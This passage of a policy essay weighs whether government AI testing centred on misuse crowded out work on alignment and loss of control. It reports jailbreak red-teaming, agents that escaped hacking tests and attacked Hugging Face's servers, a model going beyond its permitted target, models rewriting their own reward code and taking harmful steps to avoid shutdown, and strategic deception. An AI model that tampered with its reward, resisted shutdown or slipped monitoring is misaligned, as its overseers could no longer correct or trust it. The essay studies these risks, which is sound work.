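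AISI has refused since its founding to declare any system safe, and its reports usually include warnings about how to read them. Not all of these warnings guard against false reassurance. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an exercise in which models had to find their own way into a company network where nobody had planted a weakness. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. This warning is meant to stop readers from overestimating how dangerous the public versions are.

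AISI's headline on that exercise was also bad news, since both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest network it had built. An institute that mainly wanted to reassure people would hardly lead with that result. AISI's cyber work shows the public that models are becoming better at hacking, which is unlikely to create an illusion of safety.

These statements come from specialists, ministers and companies, and don't show what the public believes. To find out, a survey would have to tell people that a government had tested a model, then ask what they thought the test covered, such as weapons, honesty, children's safety or jobs. A general poll on attitudes to AI wouldn't answer this, because someone can fear AI and still assume that a tested model is safe.

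The evidence that people treat misuse tests as general clearance is therefore mixed. Some phrases are loose, and some rating and access systems focus on misuse. But the bodies that run the tests have mostly rejected the broader reading, and none of these examples includes a government assurance of general safety based only on misuse results, which would be the strongest evidence.

### Does "safetywashing" apply to governments?

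In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for misleadingly presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as safety improvements. They compared safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capabilities and the computing power used in training.

Suppose a researcher ranks 30 models by general knowledge and reasoning, and then by a safety benchmark. If the two lists are almost the same, the benchmark mostly measures general ability. A company that trains a bigger model will then get a better "safety" score without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety research should pursue goals that researchers can measurably separate from general progress in capabilities.

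Misuse safeguards do rather well by this standard. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and so the same underlying capabilities, which means only the safeguards can explain why Fable blocks requests that Mythos allows. When AISI's testers needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak, that was probably real progress, since companies had worked hard on preventing such jailbreaks. A government that reports this progress is not safetywashing in the original sense.

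The argument fits governments better in a looser form, in which the measure is sound but someone presents progress on one part of safety as progress on the whole. Ministers have a motive to do this because they want businesses to trust AI enough to adopt it, as Peter Kyle argued when he renamed AISI. The December press release fits this description, but a single phrase is weak evidence of a pattern, and AISI's alarming results on hacking are evidence against one.

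People can make the same mistake with tests of alignment. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned". OpenAI supports this claim with a test inspired by the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task that may tempt it to go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

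This is a large improvement in an important behaviour unrelated to malicious users. It also raises the original safetywashing worry, because a more capable model can solve more of the hard tasks without cheating. The impossible tasks are more informative because extra skill doesn't help with them. Separate results for the hard and impossible tasks would show how much of the improvement came from better behaviour.

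Testers should also report the number of runs behind a score of zero. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, its chance of behaving well in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean runs, a tester could fairly confidently rule out a rate above 1%, but not a rate of one in 1,000. The result would apply only to this kind of temptation. A model that never attacks the wrong server might still mislead its user about whether it had finished the job.

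### The case for partial tests

Defenders of partial testing can reasonably reply that a test misleads no one if it states its limits. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, states in its opening sentence that the non-profit assessed only biological misuse. It also explains which versions of the model SecureBio tested and when it received them. Readers would not suppose that SecureBio had checked whether the model obeys its operators.

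The test was also useful because it was narrow. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, three weeks before release. SecureBio found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people ordering dangerous genetic material. It reported this within four days, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused these requests throughout. A broader assessment in the same three weeks might well have missed the problem.

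The reply applies best to people who read the reports. The stated limits of a result tend to disappear as it passes from a technical paper to a press release and then to a headline, and decision-makers often see only the press release and the headline.

Even when evaluators are honest about the limits of their work, someone still has to decide who should test the rest. SecureBio looked at biology, METR at automated research and AISI at whatever it had access to. Each could describe its own work accurately while a risk that none of them covered went untested. In the September release, no outside body was responsible for checking Anthropic's alignment assessment, and no single evaluator was to blame for that.

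A company can also describe its tests precisely and still be vague about what result would stop a release. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, criticizes Anthropic's cards for this. He says the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low. But he rejects Anthropic's judgement that the model stays below the company's threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was already making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

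Some outsiders now review the documents themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the AI security centre at the research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Such reviews can catch a missing limitation or a claim that nobody could check, but they can't replace testing, and Simula did not set out to evaluate the models.

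### Did false reassurance reduce other work?

To show that the illusion did damage, a critic would need to find decisions it changed. For example, a minister might have turned down an alignment project because a model had resisted jailbreaks. A company might have dropped a test for deception after a good result on a test for weapons misuse, or a bank might have skipped its own checks because it had heard that AISI tested the model. The best evidence would be a document from the time that gave such a reason for the decision.

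This mechanism differs from crowding out through budgets, which can leave alignment short of funds without misleading anyone. An official who knows that alignment is untested may still spend the money on weapons testing because it seems more urgent.

In most known examples, work on misuse instead exposed a problem with alignment and led people to do more about it. AISI's cyber test of Mythos 5 led to an investigation of the model's alignment, which AISI justified partly on the grounds that people increasingly let models carry out long tasks without supervision. The test also led AISI to stop providing internet access as standard in its cyber exercises, according to Anthropic. Incidents in cyber tests led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating, and OpenAI built a new test of behaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

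However, these examples all began with something going wrong, and a failed test attracts attention. An illusion of coverage would come from tests that went well, which organisations seldom investigate. The examples are therefore evidence that the two kinds of work can support each other, but they can't rule out that reassuring results caused neglect elsewhere.

OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but was not running it on the hacking tests from which the agents escaped. If staff left it off because they thought of hacking tests as a way to learn about misuse by criminals, then a focus on misuse led them to overlook the danger from the model itself. They may instead have trusted the sandbox, or not got round to turning the software on. OpenAI's internal messages from the spring of 2026 could show which explanation is right, and Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed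 the company about the breach.

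## Did the focus on misuse cause the neglect of alignment?

A government can prioritize misuse and neglect alignment without the first causing the second. It is doubtful that Britain has neglected alignment at all, because AISI funds alignment research and tests how models behave. The US government has much less of this work on record. One account of the connection is that work on misuse displaces work on alignment, while the opposing account is that it lays the groundwork for it.

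### Crowding out or capacity building?

The argument that misuse work crowded out alignment work starts from the small size of the testing bodies. Suppose ten testers get a new model two weeks before launch, which gives them 100 working days in total. If tests for biology, chemistry and hacking take 90 of those days, the remaining ten are too few for a serious study of how the model behaves when its inputs suggest it is not being monitored.

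A new body may also have only one chance to tell ministers what the problem is. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, responded to AISI's new name in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), warning of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The group pointed out that people speak of safety when something itself might be faulty, such as an aircraft, and of security when they fear an attack. An official who has learned to think about attackers may never ask whether a model could go wrong by itself.

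On the capacity-building account, misuse tests give a government staff who know how to experiment on models and access to models before release, and alignment researchers need both. Good results also earn trust. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's departing chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that teams that use their freedom within government to get results tend to receive more of it.

The two accounts lead to different expectations.

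| Situation | If misuse crowds alignment out | If misuse builds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A testing body takes on more misuse work | Alignment gets a smaller share of staff and testing time | Alignment work starts or grows later, using the same access and skills |
| The budget is tight | Alignment loses first | Both kinds of work suffer |
| Misuse tests succeed | Officials ask for more misuse tests | Officials support a wider programme |

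Both effects could occur in the same institute, and without spending figures for each risk, outsiders can't check the shares directly.

### What insiders describe

The order of events at AISI fits capacity building fairly well. Irving recalled in *Why I joined AISI* that when he started in April 2024, most of the technical work was testing models for worrying capabilities and testing their safeguards. While deciding whether to take the job, he had asked what would be left for him to do. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control.

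That November, *Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, listed what the institute's tests covered: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. They argued that if people worried that models might resist human control, AISI should measure that too. In 2025 AISI announced that it had built its evaluations and would now scale up research on remedies for both misuse and loss of control.

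Irving says AISI worked on misuse before loss of control because misuse was the more mature problem. Developers agreed on the details of how jailbreaks might help someone make a biological weapon, and they already had defences, so AISI could concentrate on breaking them. Experts disagreed about whether loss of control was even plausible. When AISI began its research on control, no developer had defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate some and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors like the ones AISI simulated.

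Irving is sympathetic to AISI, since he was recruiting for it in the same essay and planned to keep advising it. The sequence is also weaker evidence than it looks. Irving, who had led an alignment team at DeepMind, agreed to join AISI within weeks of its founding, so the institute wanted alignment expertise before its misuse tests had brought it any benefit.

A better example of misuse work earning influence came in April 2026. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report. Irving writes that governments took up those results widely. AISI had already awarded its first alignment grants by then, so this success can't have caused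 them. It may have helped win the extra £120 million that ministers promised in October.

In the United States, Paul Christiano's time at the centre could support either account. He was its head of AI safety while it was still the AI Safety Institute, and NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* described his main job as testing models for "capabilities of national security concern". One of the best-known alignment researchers therefore joined the government to do something close to misuse testing. That looks like crowding out if it kept him from alignment work, but like capacity building if it gave an alignment expert a government role he could not otherwise have had.

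In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. He remains a senior adviser at the US centre, but the foundation says he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. The centre has therefore lost its most prominent alignment specialist as a tester because of a conflict of interest, not because it preferred weapons tests.

None of these insiders describes an alignment project that officials dropped to make room for work on misuse. This is only weak evidence that misuse work didn't displace alignment work, because people who still advise an institute have reasons not to mention a dropped project.

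### Comparing Britain and the United States

The UK and US governments both adopted the language of security in 2025, but their testing bodies then diverged on alignment. AISI launched the Alignment Project within six months of its renaming, while the US centre published very little on the subject.

Security language alone does not explain why the US government neglected alignment, because the British government also used such language and kept funding alignment. Britain's AISI did so even under an interim director from GCHQ, whose appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

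The same language can also be used to argue for alignment. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, treats alignment as a national security problem. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, set up a Frontier Security Institute to serve as a "translation layer" between advanced AI and the national security agencies (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026).

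Misuse testing doesn't reliably lead to alignment work either. By May 2026 the US centre had skilled staff, testing agreements and plenty of experience, all of which should have helped it do more alignment work, but its published work on alignment hardly grew.

The comparison can't settle much more than this, because the two countries differed in several other ways. AISI has several times the money and staff of the US centre, and more influence. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer found that the US centre was only peripherally involved in the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models, although its staff seem to have tested one of them days earlier.

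The two governments also divided alignment work among agencies differently. The White House called for funding of interpretability and control research a week before the Alignment Project began, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted, but it assigned the research to DARPA. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the plan and hoped it would extend to topics that industry neglects. Looking only at the centre may therefore miss some American alignment work. Britain also funds such work outside AISI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency's Safeguarded AI programme, announced in 2024, had £59 million, almost four times the Alignment Project's funding at launch.

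The two cases differ in at least four ways, and any of these differences, alone or combined, could have produced the result. AISI is large enough to make misuse its top priority and still have staff for its fourth or fifth, but the US centre may not be. If so, the same focus on misuse would crowd out alignment in America but not in Britain. The record fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the Trump administration had little interest in the subject.

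The United States emphasized misuse before it adopted new language in 2025. The 2024 joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no propensity evaluation, and Christiano's official role already stressed national security. The 2025 wording is therefore unlikely to have caused the neglect of alignment. The emphasis on misuse could still be a cause, because it dates from 2023 and could have been crowding out alignment from the start.

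The American result is also incomplete, because the centre may have unpublished alignment results. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

### Politics, companies and access

The change of administration in January 2025 explains several developments that the crowding out of alignment by misuse does not. That February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The US centre's staff were not invited. A week later, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the centre, most of whose staff were probationary employees, in its mass firing of such employees. A former senior Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word safety might do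 no harm at first, but that losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous later.

Those firings would have removed both weapons testers and alignment researchers. If misuse work were crowding out alignment work, alignment work should shrink while misuse work grows, whereas hostility to the centre should damage both. Most of what happened to the centre in 2026 damaged both, including the removal of a director in April and the halt to publication in June. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department also took down a section of its website about the testing agreements, without explanation.

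The hostility was uneven, though, because Lutnick's mandate protected cyber, biological and chemical testing by name. The emphasis on misuse may even have helped the centre survive. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House, wrote about the institute in early 2025, after the threat of mass firings had passed. His *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in Hyperdimensional, argued that the Biden administration had made AI safety "hopelessly broad" and had made the whole subject polarising by grouping bias and misinformation with catastrophe. He wanted to keep the institute and give it more money because it tested what models could do "in the hands of determined malicious actors".

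Ball later became the organising author of the AI Action Plan, which gave the centre more to do. There is no evidence that his article changed anyone's mind. Still, it illustrates how capacity building is supposed to work, because he used an institute's work on misuse to defend an organisation that also employed alignment researchers.

His later interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, suggests two other pressures. He said that the White House chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead. Someone with that horizon will more readily act on a model that can break into a bank today than on research that might produce results in 2030. He also said that Biden's order was unpopular in Silicon Valley. Dislike of regulation also favors work on misuse, because a company can fix a weak filter after a voluntary test, while some proposed answers to loss of control, such as limits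 on how fast capabilities may grow, would need binding rules.

There is little evidence that companies lobbied governments to ignore alignment. Transformer reports that several business leaders were involved in the "war of influence" over the restrictions on Anthropic's models, but that dispute was about access to the models, not which risks to test. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the US centre more support, and several companies contribute to the Alignment Project.

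Companies have had a less direct influence through the access they allow. In 2023 British officials asked the leading developers for their models' weights, but the companies refused, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Officials soon realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned, and concluded that staying on good terms with the companies was more important than getting the weights. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. The testers could ask about a harmless virus to find out whether a model could help with a dangerous one.

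This arrangement suits misuse testing better than alignment research. A tester can use a chat window to learn whether a model will design an experiment, but can't use one to look inside the model for hidden aims. Irving told TIME that ruling out dangerous behaviour would take far more resources, and that some of the experiments could take place only at the companies. More than a year later, The Star reported that AISI's researchers still received no information about how the top models are trained. Limited access could therefore have led governments to focus on misuse even without any lobbying. It made alignment work harder, but AISI has still run propensity evaluations.

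### The case for putting misuse first

Officials may have prioritized misuse simply because the evidence for it was stronger. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. After its own CBRN tests, Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. Ball quotes both companies and argues that anyone who dismisses such risks as science fiction has to explain why the companies are wrong or lying. In *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025*, Haykel describes a cyber-espionage campaign later that year as the first reported to be AI-orchestrated. The evidence on loss of control at that time came mostly from experiments in artificial settings.

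Governments are also well placed to work on misuse. Ball thinks assessing biological risks and large cyberattacks is obviously a government function, and governments hold secrets about weapons that companies can't see. Testing for misuse can also bring quick benefits. The Star describes AISI's testers sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. In another exercise, they needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

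The priority was also easier to defend politically. Just before Trump took office, TIME noted that many rank-and-file Republicans supported AI rules focused on national security. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* suggested that AISI's new name might mark a turn from existential risk to "more mundane but urgent risks". It also argued for a government testing body, whatever its name.

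One weak part of this defence is the claim that governments can leave alignment to the companies because they have the models and the researchers. Irving believed something like this when he left DeepMind, and now calls it "a bad take". Company safety teams, he argues, tend to settle on a narrow range of strategies, and it isn't clear that these will be enough. The rest of the defence supports making misuse the top priority, but doesn't justify neglecting alignment.

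### How good was the evidence on loss of control?

If officials followed the evidence, it matters how strong the evidence on loss of control really was. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of AI systems. From published accounts of how humans might lose control, they drew eight properties that could contribute to it. Three of the six researchers then scored each study, separately for each property it covered, on three questions:

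- **Construct validity:** did the test measure the intended property, or something else such as memorised answers?
- **Content validity:** did it cover the whole of the property?
- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the experiment?

The majority view decided whether each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if most scores were "proceed with caution", the property was rated "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study had found against it. If most were "reasonable", the rating was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers combined the studies of each property in a similar way, and then asked how the result would change under a stricter or more generous scorer.

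| Property | Studies | Judgment | Stricter scorer | More generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from good training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
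| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (cheating to get a reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is under test) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
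| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase grades the strength of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Of the 25 gradings in their main table, 20 pointed towards a dangerous property and five pointed away from one. But no study pointing towards danger received the top grade, and no study in either group scored well on external validity.

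Two experiments show why the grades were low. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not fully remove this behavior. However, it occurred less than 1% of the time, and it followed training that might never arise naturally. Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in scenarios where they faced shutdown, and some took harmful steps to prevent it. Harmful action was the only way for a model to protect its goal in these scenarios, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given.

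The grading was not wholly independent, because the scorers had access to problems that AI models had found in each study. Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the team chose studies for their influence, and influential studies tend to report striking results. Both facts would tend to raise the grades, which makes the modest verdict more credible.

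A more serious limit is that the team stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and covered only systems released by the middle of that year. The conclusion on situational awareness already looks out of date, because newer models so often suspect that they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so on real servers, which gives that evidence some of the realism the experiments lacked. But it bears mainly on agency and reward hacking, and much less on a permanent loss of control.

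The paper therefore gives stronger support to officials' decision to put misuse first in 2025 than to making the same decision, for the same reason, at the end of 2026.

### Preparing before the evidence is complete

Uuk and colleagues do not think weak evidence justifies waiting, citing the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. They also doubt that the evidence will ever match the evidence on simpler risks. Nobody can responsibly release a model to see whether it escapes permanently, so the most dangerous properties may never be tested under fully realistic conditions. A regulator who demands equal proof for every risk will therefore always rank loss of control too low.

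Another reason to start early is that remedies take time to develop. A government can wait for better evidence only while there is enough time to develop a remedy before the danger arrives. Fixing a leaky filter may take only days, so there is usually time to see the problem first. But Irving wrote in 2024 that every existing approach to alignment still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and that many of the problems had been known for years. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If he is right and alignment takes five, even work started immediately would finish too late.

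Christiano's estimates are similarly short-term. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and argues that recent incidents show the danger is not just theoretical. He calls these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. But even if his three-year estimate is ten times too high, there would still be a 1.5% risk of an outcome that he says could kill most people.

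Slower dangers are another reason to start early. Peter Wallich, who used to work at AISI, warns in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that small gaps don't look like a problem until they add up. As organisations build AI into more of their work, they could gradually lose sight of what it is doing, without any single event that would count as evidence.

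Precaution doesn't determine how much to spend, however. An engineered pandemic would be irreversible too, and there is stronger evidence that AI could help cause one. Uuk and colleagues accept that no society has the resources to guard against every imaginable risk, and they advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. They point out that some tests, such as those of persuasion and self-copying, help assess both kinds of risk.

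Work on misuse and alignment competes most for testers' time before a launch. There is a good case for putting misuse first there, because a finding can lead to a fix within days. The two compete much less for research grants. Universities can work on alignment for years without using the time of the people who test models for anthrax recipes, so a government that puts misuse first in its tests does not need to do the same in its research budget.
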